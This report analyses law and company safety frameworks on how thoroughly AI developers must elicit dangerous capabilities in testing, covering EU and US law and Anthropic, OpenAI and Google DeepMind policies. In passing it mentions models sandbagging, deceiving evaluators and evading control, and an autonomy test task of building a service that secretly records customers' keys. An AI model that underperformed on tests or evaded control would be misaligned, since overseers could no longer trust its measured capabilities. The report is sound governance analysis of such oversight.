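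In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice held that the defence depends on the most advanced knowledge available, not on industry practice or what the producer itself knew. That knowledge must, however, have been accessible when the product went into circulation. The Advocate General, who advised the court, gave the example of research published only in Chinese in a local journal in Manchuria, which a European producer could not be expected to find. The Commission lost the case because it had not shown that British courts would misapply their law.

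The American case is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1932. Two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Neither had a working radio, so their crews missed the weather warnings that had sent other tugs into harbour. Most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. He gave heavy weight to the fact that radios were cheap and available. Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but insisted that courts have the last word.

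The development-risk defence may soon matter to AI developers directly. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 directive for products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 and explicitly covers software. It keeps the defence but extends the relevant period to the whole time the product is within the manufacturer's control, which includes the ability to supply updates. A developer that hosts its own model could therefore lose the defence if a technique published after release would have revealed the problem. Injured people with a plausible claim can ask a court to order disclosure of relevant evidence, which might include elicitation records. It is still unclear whether a model is "defective" if it gives a criminal dangerous help.

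### How hard is "best"?

Most of the case law on best efforts comes from contracts. English judges usually say "best endeavours", and at first they read the phrase strictly. In *Sheffield District Railway v Great Central Railway* (1911), a railway company had promised to use its best endeavours to develop traffic on another company's line. This meant it had to "leave no stone unturned", within the limits of reason. In *IBM v Rockware Glass* (1980), IBM had agreed to buy land if it could get planning permission, and had promised to use its best endeavours to get that permission. The local council refused, and the Court of Appeal held that IBM should have appealed to the government minister, because a prudent and determined owner who wanted the permission would have done so.

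A company may have to lose money to keep such a promise. In *Jet2.com v Blackpool Airport* (2012), an airport that had promised its best endeavours to promote an airline's low-cost services had to stay open outside normal hours for the airline's flights, even at a loss. One of the three appeal judges dissented because he thought the promise was too vague to support that duty. In the American case *Bloor v. Falstaff Brewing* (1979), a brewer bought a rival's beer brand and promised its best efforts to keep sales high, then cut back on marketing to protect its profits. The court didn't expect the brewer to bankrupt itself, but found that it had put its own profits too far ahead of its promise.

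American lawyers who draft merger agreements often treat "best efforts", "reasonable best efforts" and "commercially reasonable efforts" as progressively weaker duties, but Delaware judges, who hear many of these disputes, have found little practical difference between them.

EU copyright law also uses the term "best efforts". Under Article 17 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019), a platform is liable for infringing uploads unless it can show, among other things, that it made best efforts to keep specified works off its site "in accordance with high industry standards of professional diligence". The directive therefore measures effort partly by what good companies in the industry do.

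The meaning of "best efforts" was disputed as soon as member states began to put the directive into national law. *The Implementation of the Copyright Directive in Italy* (Bassini and De Gregorio, 2021) describes it as one of the main points of debate. The Spanish version says "greatest efforts", which the law firm Cuatrecasas considers a questionable translation in *EC guidance on art 17 of the copyright and related rights*. The Commission answered that the phrase has a single EU meaning and that proportionality limits what platforms must do. Under its non-binding guidance, a platform that ignores information from rightholders should be presumed to have failed in its duty until it proves otherwise (European Audiovisual Observatory, *Guidance on Article 17 of Directive on Copyright*).

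### A developer leaves out a published scaffold

Suppose that researchers publish a scaffold, with its code, that roughly doubles models' success on a cyber test. Four months later a developer releases a new model, which it tested only with its own older scaffold. The model solved 24% of the tasks, and the developer's threshold is 40%. With the published scaffold it would have solved 48%. No other developer uses the new scaffold in its tests. (The case and its numbers are invented.)

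The developer complies under a custom standard because it did what everyone else in the industry did. It would also meet the Code's "best practice" standard for the same reason. An American court hearing a negligence claim might still find it negligent, because the scaffold, like the radios in *The T.J. Hooper*, was new, cheap and available, and could have helped prevent serious harm.

Under a forefront standard the developer is in breach, because the public scaffold worked and was much more effective than the one it used. It doesn't matter that competitors also ignored the public scaffold, or that the developer's team hadn't heard of it. The developer could defend itself by showing that its private scaffold was just as good, or that it had tried the published one on an early version of the model and found no gain. It could hardly argue that a score of 24% conclusively ruled out the risk,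 because a doubling was enough to cross the threshold.

Under a best-efforts standard, the result depends on what the developer did. If its engineers knew of the scaffold and skipped it to meet the release date, they failed to do what a determined tester would have done. Cost would be a weak excuse, since the extra runs would take only a few thousand dollars at the prices AISI reported. If a competent team searched the literature and missed the paper, the developer has probably complied. The imaginary owner in *IBM v Rockware Glass* wants the permission, so the equivalent tester wants to find the capability. That makes the case useful here, because a real developer usually hopes there is nothing to find.

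The standards also give different results when the facts change:

| The scaffold | Custom | Forefront | Best efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published four months before release, used by nobody else | Complies | Breach | Breach if the developer knew of it or barely looked |
| Published four days before release | Complies | Probably complies at first | Complies |
| A competitor's secret | Complies | Probably complies | Complies |
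| The developer's own secret, left out of the test | Complies | Probably breach | Breach |
| Already used by most other developers | Breach | Breach | Probably breach |

The Code deals reasonably with the scaffold published four days before release. The developer can go ahead with the release but would have to look at the new scaffold soon afterwards, because a material improvement in evaluation methods is one of the listed reasons for updating its Model Report.

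It is harder to say whether a developer must use methods it has kept secret. Objective tests normally disregard what a company privately knows, but the European Court of Justice asked whether knowledge was accessible, and a developer's own methods are accessible to it. Leaving out its best scaffold would also be inconsistent with minimising the risk of under-elicitation.

### Why elicitation fits these doctrines badly

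The invented case is easier than most real ones would be because the scaffold was public. Many of the best methods may be trade secrets, since a scaffold that helps a model score higher on hacking tests may also make it better at paid programming work. Schmitz raises a similar problem in IT security, where a tool may not count as "available" if its only vendor offers it to competitors on abusive terms. If secret methods don't count, the legal state of the art could fall well behind what the leading companies can do.

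The AI Office may know from the Model Reports that one company's method works far better than another's. But it has to keep the reports confidential, and it would be unfair to blame a company for not using a method it had no way to discover. The AI Office could ask a provider why its scores seem low, but it couldn't tell the provider which method to copy.

Another problem is that a scaffold's effect depends on the model. An encryption method or a factory chimney filter works about equally well for most users, so experts can rank such techniques in advance. A scaffold that doubles one model's score may not improve its successor's, because the successor may already plan and correct its errors unaided. A provider often can't know which technique is most effective until it has tried several, so the forefront can't simply be a list of approved tools. A court might do better to ask whether the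 provider tried a good range of recent techniques on this model and kept the ones that worked.

Timing is also a problem because methods improve within months, while a legal dispute can last for years. A judge would have to reconstruct what was known in the week testing ended. The 1985 product liability rules looked at what was known when the product went into circulation. The GDPR duty continues for as long as the organisation processes the data. The Code falls between the two, with a full assessment before release and updates afterwards.

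### Who could give the phrase a definite content?

German IT security had the same problem from 2015, when a new law required operators of critical infrastructure to protect their systems to the "state of the art" without defining the term. An industry association, TeleTrusT, set up a task force to define it. The resulting guideline (TeleTrusT, 2023) uses a published method to rate individual measures, such as multi-factor authentication and disk encryption, and is meant to be updated every two years. It isn't binding, but auditors, buyers and supervisory authorities often refer to it, according to Clyde & Co's *Recalibrating IT security* (2025). A similar guideline for elicitation would need much more frequent updates.

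The German experience also shows how the standard can move back towards custom. The national cybersecurity office, the BSI, says that one can determine the state of the art from existing standards or from models proven in practice. This is hard to reconcile with *Kalkar*, where the judges said that the state of the art does not depend on practical confirmation. The BSI may also approve security standards that an industry proposes for itself, as it did for the water sector in 2017. TeleTrusT found it unclear what criteria either side had used. Schmitz warns that industry associations have an interest in winning approval for what they already regard as best practice, which may fall short of the state of the art.

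No European harmonised standard covers elicitation yet. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have concentrated on the AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems. The Commission's guidelines explain key concepts, such as which models and companies the rules cover, but not when elicitation reaches the state of the art. Signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently (European Commission). The taskforce could agree on a common reading of Appendix 3.2, though its members are the companies that would have to meet it.

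In *GPAI Code of Practice*, ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that took part in the consultations on the Code, welcomes the final text as clearer than the earlier drafts, whose references to "state-of-the-art" techniques it had found vague. But it sees too much industry influence in the Code, which it says relies heavily on existing industry practice and largely formalises what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already doing. This criticism doesn't fit the Code's wording on elicitation, which explicitly goes beyond accepted practice. It may still prove right about the Code's effect if the AI Office has only the companies' own practice to compare a provider with.

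The AI Office can interpret the phrase by its purpose without waiting for a standard. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a GovAI technical report, takes this approach to another vague duty, the requirement that providers describe how they intend their models to behave. It argues that the description must include every detail that could significantly affect the risk, because its purpose is to help the AI Office judge a provider's safeguards. By the same reasoning, a provider's elicitation would be good enough only if it omitted no accessible technique that was likely to change the conclusion about risk. Omitting the scaffold fails that test, but omitting a technique that lets the model solve two more tasks in a hundred would usually pass. Technical guidance from evaluators and government institutes could help the AI Office decide which techniques to ask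 about.

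## What do laws and commitments outside the EU require?

The main laws outside the EU leave the quality of elicitation to the developer. Three American states make large developers publish how they test for catastrophic risk and follow what they published. The US federal government relies on developers voluntarily giving it access to new models, and most other countries rely on guidance or company promises.

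### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier models", which are those trained with more than 10^26 operations. That is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, so a model can fall under the Code but outside SB 53. Most of the Act's duties apply only to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

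These large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they approach "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, according to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only incidents to which the model contributes by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A model that only advises a human hacker therefore seems to fall outside the definition, although the Code covers it.

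SB 53 sets no level of effort for these assessments. The word "elicit" appears only in the definition of a critical safety incident, which excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". When a large developer releases a model, it must also publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The summary doesn't have to state which tools the model had or how many attempts it got.

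The law is stricter about false or misleading statements. A developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models, and a large developer may not make one about its compliance with its own framework. The codified version in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* exempts a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Both conditions must hold, so a sincere belief that a model is harmless isn't enough. A court would have to ask whether the developer's tests made that belief reasonable, which could indirectly create a modest elicitation standard.

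California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, which is at most 0.2% of its annual revenue. The penalty also applies to a company that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", so a voluntary promise about elicitation becomes enforceable once it is in the framework. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, is a sample for companies that want one document to satisfy both the Code and SB 53. It includes a commitment to "state-of-the-art elicitation techniques". A developer that published those words in its California framework could owe a penalty for weak elicitation. If it wrote only that it "evaluates models for cyber risk", it would have promised almost nothing, so SB 53 gives developers a legal reason to prefer vaguer wording.

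### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to SB 53. She had objected that the first version imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

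The amended text, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January, also leaves elicitation to the developer but requires more description. A framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, including how it assesses its thresholds. A framework that mentioned neither tools nor repeated attempts would arguably not meet that requirement. A new office in the state's financial services department can add reporting and publication requirements, so it could ask for information on elicitation without a new law. The text does not expressly let the office set a standard for the tests themselves. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

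In July 2026, Illinois became the third state to enact an AI safety law and the first to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the framework requirement and annual audits both begin in 2028. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, may see unredacted documents, and reports whether the developer "has substantially complied". An auditor could therefore discover that a company skipped fine-tuning it had promised, but would have no commitment to check if the company never promised any.

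### The stricter texts that failed

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, came closer to imposing a duty to elicit well. It would have made developers responsible for hazardous capabilities. According to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, an early version covered these capabilities "even if they would not manifest but for fine tuning" and other modifications by outside experts, so a developer couldn't have relied on a test of the unmodified model. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee later described SB 53 as much narrower and "very light-touch".

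The first version of RAISE, reprinted in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), implied elicitation without using the word. It required developers to describe a testing procedure that covered whether someone could raise the risk by modifying the model, running it with more computation or combining it with other software, which correspond closely to fine-tuning, a larger inference budget and a scaffold. Developers also had to keep records detailed enough for third parties to repeat the tests, and could not release a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The amendments removed all these provisions and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of the original amounts. The loss of the replication records may matter most for elicitation, because they would have let an outsider rerun a weak test with better tools.

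### What each kind of law would catch

A disclosure law such as SB 53 punishes a developer for misdescribing its elicitation, while a performance duty such as the Code's punishes it for eliciting badly. In the invented example from the discussion of the Code, a company's model solved 8 of 100 hacking tasks on its own, 31 with a coding agent and 56 in the full test, against a threshold of 50. Suppose the company is concerned about an agent that attacks networks unsupervised, so that SB 53 applies.

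| What the company did | What it published | SB 53 | The Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran only the bare model | "8 of 100, one attempt, no tools" | Probably no violation | Breach |
| Ran only the bare model | "8 of 100, with our customers' tools" | Violation | Breach |
| Ran only the bare model, though its framework promised a coding agent | An accurate account | Violation | Breach |
| Ran the full test and found 56 | "8 of 100, below our threshold" | Violation | Elicitation adequate, but false reporting may break other duties |

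A harder case is a company that ran only the bare model and published "8 of 100, below our threshold" without mentioning the missing tools. The statement is literally true, but a reader would take the score as a measure of what the model can do. The attorney general could call the statement misleading, and the company would answer that it believed what it published. That defence would probably fail if its engineers had already seen the score of 31. If they had never tried the coding agent, that would help the company, at least on the question of good faith.

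The main weakness of disclosure as a way to regulate elicitation is that a company that doesn't look for a capability has less to hide and so runs less legal risk. A performance duty removes that advantage, but it is harder to enforce. A prosecutor can prove a statement false by comparing the published report with the company's own test logs, but to prove that elicitation was bad, someone has to show what better elicitation would have involved, and perhaps carry it out.

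Opinions differ on whether disclosure is enough. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a Washington think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This is a good argument against a list of approved scaffolds, but a weaker one against a duty to follow the state of the art, like the Code's. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) finds SB 53 "foundational but limited" and questions whether a law centred on disclosure can deal with catastrophic risk. For elicitation, that doubt seems justified unless developers publish enough detail for outsiders to spot a weak test.

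### The federal government

President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A month later, Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the Justice Department might challenge RAISE. But an executive order can't repeal state laws, and Congress hasn't passed a federal law to replace them.

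Two drafts from 2026 would override state laws, with different effects on elicitation. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed requiring large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. This House draft would largely apply the states' disclosure model at the federal level. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. A safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

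The Senate's September draft would go further by imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A duty of care is a performance duty, so a court could ask whether a careful developer would have tried the coding agent, much as Learned Hand asked about radios on tugs.

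An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. That is about as long as the Code's example of 20 business days, so government testers could do the elicitation themselves instead of judging the developer's attempt. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, tests models by agreement with their developers and is the obvious body for this. But according to *The Information*, the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework in early November, so outsiders can't tell what standard of testing applies.

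The arrangement may also be less voluntary than it sounds. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. An October analysis in *Lawfare* calls the result a licensing system in practice.

The federal text closest to an elicitation standard is a draft guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that houses CAISI. NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, sets out best practices for managing the risk that people will misuse a model to cause harm. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) lists it as a second public draft, open for comment until March 2025. The draft recommends that developers identify likely attackers and assess the model with them in mind, which implies elicitation but does not explicitly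 call for it. The guide is not binding, but state law could give it some force. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer incorporates "national standards", and a final version of the guide would be an obvious candidate.

### Voluntary commitments

Companies made their first joint promises on testing at the White House in July 2023. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI committed to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems", meaning adversarial testing by people inside and outside the company. The commitments don't mention elicitation, but they imply a little of it because they include paying attention to "the effects of system interaction and tool use", which a company could hardly do by testing only a bare model.

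The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies accepted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, added what amount to capability thresholds. Signatories promised to set levels at which severe risks would be intolerable and to monitor "how close a model or system is to such a breach". This, too, only implies elicitation, because a company that under-elicits its model will misjudge how close the model is to those levels. The signatories also promised to publish safety frameworks, which SB 53 later made a legal duty for the largest developers. Further promises made in New Delhi in February 2026 cover testing in more languages and data on how people use AI. They don't strengthen the Seoul text on dangerous capabilities.

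### Asia and Britain

China's *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), from the national cybersecurity standards committee, sets out detailed tests of whether a model's answers are acceptable, not of what the model is capable of. It requires providers to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and models to give acceptable answers at least 90% of the time. The questions mostly concern prohibited or harmful content, so a model can do well by refusing.

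South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, but does not specify testing methods. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 does not require testing, and the red-teaming guide from the country's AI Safety Institute is only advice. Britain has no statute on the subject, so its AI Security Institute depends on developers' cooperation for access to unreleased models.

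A report for the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led organisation, is closer to the Western approach, though it doesn't represent any government's position. The report, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), calls for evaluations of dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance, where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also assesses how prepared 24 countries were to govern advanced AI, and finds that most had reasonably good institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation and in verifying compliance.

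## What have developers promised in their safety frameworks?

A large developer that breaks its own safety framework can now owe a penalty in California, so the exact wording of these frameworks matters. Most contain some promise about elicitation, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists elicitation among the features that recur across companies. The promises differ in which version of the model the company tests, whose resources its testers have to match, whether they fine-tune the model, what margin they leave for later improvement, and what the company reports.

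### Anthropic's first rules

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with models of the time at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help.

Anthropic (2023) counted a model as ASL-3 if it had such an ability immediately or after extra work costing less than 1% of its total training cost. This work would use the best elicitation techniques the company knew, including fine-tuning, scaffolds, tools and prompts. Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't lower its level, because someone who stole the model could almost certainly remove that training within the same budget.

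The rules for testing autonomy were the most detailed. Each task would take a human expert two to eight hours. In one example, the model had to build a working imitation of Anthropic's own service that secretly recorded customers' access keys. Testers would first train the model on similar but not identical tasks, and train it to be as helpful as possible so that it didn't refuse. They could spend about $1,000 on each attempt, roughly the price of eight hours of an expert's time, and more if they knew of improvements they hadn't yet built. Someone also had to read the transcripts and work out why the model had failed, in case the scaffold was at fault.

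Anthropic gave its safety margin as a number too. It measured progress in "effective compute", which treats every improvement in a model as if it came from more computation. It aimed to set its tests to trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger, and to repeat them each time effective compute grew fourfold. A model that scored just under the trigger would therefore still be below the dangerous level at the next test, by a factor of 1.5. That margin is much smaller than the five to twenty times that AISI attributes to elicitation, so the plan worked only if testers had already used the good techniques. Anthropic also planned to test every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

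Under the policy, if Anthropic discovered that it had under-elicited a released model, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks.

### Why the numbers went

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the 1% allowance and the sixfold buffer with a general requirement to match the efforts expected of adversaries and to make informal forecasts of further progress. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two reasons: specific methods can go out of date as research advances, and the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. Anthropic also increased the interval for testing improvements made after training, from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often instead of testing well.

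The company had also struggled to follow the old rules. In an October 2024 entry on its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) admits that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as step-by-step prompting or picking the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. Tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer.

As of May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) put the burden of proof on the company. Testers had to show that they could not get sufficiently useful results from a model "when given enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers". They could therefore use fewer resources than an attacker would and estimate what the attacker could achieve with more. They also had to test versions without safety training, on the assumption that attackers might bypass the safeguards or steal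 the model.

Fine-tuning was still required, but the minimum was lower. Testers had to do basic fine-tuning so that the model followed instructions, used tools and seldom refused, but they only had to "consider" what more an attacker could gain from fine-tuning. Under the 2023 wording, testers would have found it hard to leave out more specialized training, such as training on several thousand virology questions, if it was among the best techniques known.

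Anthropic replaced the sixfold margin with a forecast. It had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances" in techniques that a moderately resourced group could use. This sensibly describes the purpose of a margin, but outsiders could not check it as they could have checked the sixfold figure. The findings went into a Capability Report for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who made the decision. Anthropic promised to publish key materials with sensitive information removed.

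### From ten attempts to one

Under the 2023 policy, a model passed an autonomy task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it reached the threshold if it passed half the tasks. A model with about a 7% chance of solving each task on any single try would have had an even chance of passing each one.

Anthropic reasoned that a model with a 10% success rate "can likely be easily improved to achieve a much higher success rate". The ten tries were therefore a substitute for elicitation that nobody had done yet. Anthropic's argument differs from the one about patient hackers who keep trying until something works, and it holds even if nobody can tell which of the ten attempts succeeded.

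Anthropic dropped the rule in October 2024 along with the other prespecified tests, which it said might miss new risks or be too conservative. In early 2025, it scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, by its success rate on a single attempt. Averaging several runs makes that rate more precise, but a task solved once in ten tries then adds only a tenth of a point, rather than the full point it added under the old rule.

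One argument for scoring single attempts is that an AI system working alone has to complete many steps in a row, and one that fails nine times out of ten won't get far. METR's sample framework likewise sets its cyberattack threshold at 50% reliability on challenges that take a typical expert eight hours, and it assumes that testers have already elicited the model well. But if the scaffold is mediocre, a 50% threshold on single attempts doesn't allow for the gains a better one might bring. Anthropic's reasons for dropping fixed tests explain why its policy no longer specifies ten tries, but they don't address its earlier argument for allowing ten.

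The original threshold was ambiguous. One passage of the 2023 policy defined an ASL-3 model by the 50% mark, while an appendix called the mark conservative and said it included the safety buffer. In the comments on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, one commenter insisted on the first reading. Someone replied that calling the mark a "yellow line", or early warning, differed only in terminology. The choice matters because a model that passed half the tasks already needed stronger safeguards on the first reading but was only close to needing them on the second.

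### Risk reports instead of test rules

Anthropic rewrote the policy again on 24 February 2026. Under the earlier versions, the company had committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level (GovAI, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry.

Anthropic (2026) says in its announcement that fixed capability levels turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". The company could tell that some models were close to a threshold, but not whether they had passed it. It adds that governments had been slow to act and that a single company might be unable to build the safeguards for the highest levels. In its policy, Anthropic also argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace.

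Anthropic's main new duty is to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of its publicly released models and some it uses only internally, and sets out test results, safeguards and the company's view of the overall risk. A new model doesn't automatically get its own report, but Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if the model is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public.

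In the version of Anthropic's framework effective from 8 July 2026, the word "elicitation" remains only in the log of past changes. Anthropic promises to "put significant effort into investigating" the case for risk, and names capability evaluations as one way to do so. It no longer says which version of a model it will test, whether it will fine-tune the model, or whose elicitation efforts it will match.

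The new approach lets readers of a Risk Report assess the whole argument, including any part that relies on low test scores. This is an advantage because a list of required techniques can't anticipate every weakness. METR has already reviewed one of these reports with access to confidential material. But outside review is required in only a few cases, such as when a heavily redacted report covers a model able to automate AI research, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, requests it. Outsiders also can no longer show that Anthropic skipped a promised technique.

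This may have little effect on Anthropic's legal duties. For California's SB 53, the company keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it says sets out a tiered system for evaluating capabilities. The attorney general would presumably look in that framework first for a broken promise.

### OpenAI

OpenAI adopted a beta version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. OpenAI aimed to measure the worst known case for each risk. It planned to test base models with tailored prompts, as well as versions without safeguards that it had fine-tuned for the particular kind of misuse in question. It would repeat the tests at least every time effective compute doubled.

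Under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, testers use the model's most capable settings, a version that rarely refuses, and the best available scaffolds. They adjust this setup to the access OpenAI expects an attacker to have. For example, they fine-tune a model if OpenAI will release its weights.

The revision therefore narrowed the promise on fine-tuning. That is reasonable for a model that attackers can reach only through a monitored service. It is less reasonable if customers can fine-tune the model or someone might steal its weights, which Anthropic told testers to treat as a possibility in its 2023 and 2025 policies.

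OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. The same commentary describes a plan to run automated tests often and more rigorous "Deep Dives" less often. The automated tests can miss capabilities that a Deep Dive would find, so the plan depends on setting their alarm thresholds low enough, but OpenAI set no numerical margin. OpenAI also placed sandbagging in a new group of "Research Categories", outside the three main categories of dangerous capability.

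OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the revision as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with clearer guidance on how the company evaluates models and discloses results. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had loosened its release policy. The company had previously said it would not release a model above "medium" risk, but it would now consider releasing a "high risk" model with suitable safeguards, and even a "critical risk" one if a rival had already released something similar.

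That change probably makes honest elicitation a little easier. A finding of dangerous capability could block a release under the old rule but may only lead to more safeguards under the new one, so a testing team has less reason to hope for a low score. However, such a finding no longer guarantees that the company will hold the model back, even when the elicitation was done well.

OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous capability and said it would handle it through terms of service and monitoring. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document, does cover the subject. It uses the same four risk categories as the EU's Code, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI, like Anthropic, has therefore made its promises in more than one framework.

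### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, defines "critical capability levels" and uses early-warning tests meant to detect when a model is approaching one. In the first version, the company said that it was working to give its evaluators state-of-the-art elicitation techniques, and that it aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

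The February 2025 revision dropped those intervals in favour of regular testing. It also changed the aim of elicitation to assessing the systems people were likely to build with a model, so testers would try to equip the model with scaffolding and other additions. This resembles the Code's rule on matching the expected use context more than its rule on matching attackers, because an attacker's system may not be one that people are likely to build.

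The alert threshold provides the margin. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyberattack in 2025, which meant Google DeepMind thought a revision within the next few months might reach the critical level. The company can lower the threshold or test more often if progress speeds up. How much warning it gets still depends on the elicitation, because the more a weak scaffold lowers a model's score, the later the alert comes. The framework's third version, in September 2025, added a critical level for harmful manipulation.

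### Other developers

Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025 has some of the clearest wording on elicitation in the industry. It calls for testers to fine-tune a model on the capability in question and to use prompts, tools and multi-agent setups that raise its performance. Testers must also extrapolate from their own resources to those of the actors in each threat scenario. Microsoft also planned to check every six months whether new techniques had made an existing model more capable.

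Amazon's framework, from the same month, separates tests of a model's maximum capabilities from later tests of its safeguards. That order is right for elicitation because it prevents evaluators from mistaking a refusal for a lack of ability.

Under its February 2025 framework, Meta assesses whether a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario. A low estimate of the model's contribution can come from weak elicitation or from generous assumptions about what people could do without it, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

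xAI published a draft in February 2025, promised an update within three months and released one in August. For biological weapons its main criterion was that the model should answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions. This measures whether the safeguards work, not what the model knows.

In China, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework with Concordia AI, a safety organisation, in July 2025. It sets "red lines" that models must not cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings, much like Google DeepMind's alerts.

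| Framework | Version tested | Resources to match | Fine-tuning | Margin for improvement | What the company reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Trained to be helpful and not refuse | Best techniques the company knows | Yes, within 1% of training cost | Sixfold in effective compute | Results after release, where possible |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Without safety training | Realistic attackers | Basic level required | Informal forecast | Key materials, minus sensitive details |
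| Anthropic, July 2026 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | No set margin | Risk Report every 3–6 months |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Without safeguards | Worst known case | Yes, for each kind of misuse | Retest when effective compute doubles | Scorecard of risk levels |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Hardly ever refuses | Attacker in the threat model | Depends on attackers' access | Result treated as a lower bound | Test results with major releases |
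| Google DeepMind, 2025 | With scaffolds and other additions | Systems people are likely to build | Not singled out | Early-warning alert | Aims to tell governments of serious unmitigated risk |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Enhanced for the capability tested | Actors in the threat scenario | Yes | Check every six months | Results and risk class, minus sensitive details |

### How the frameworks score

The most systematic comparison is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025), a study by the research organisation SaferAI. They graded 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 grades, they published supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

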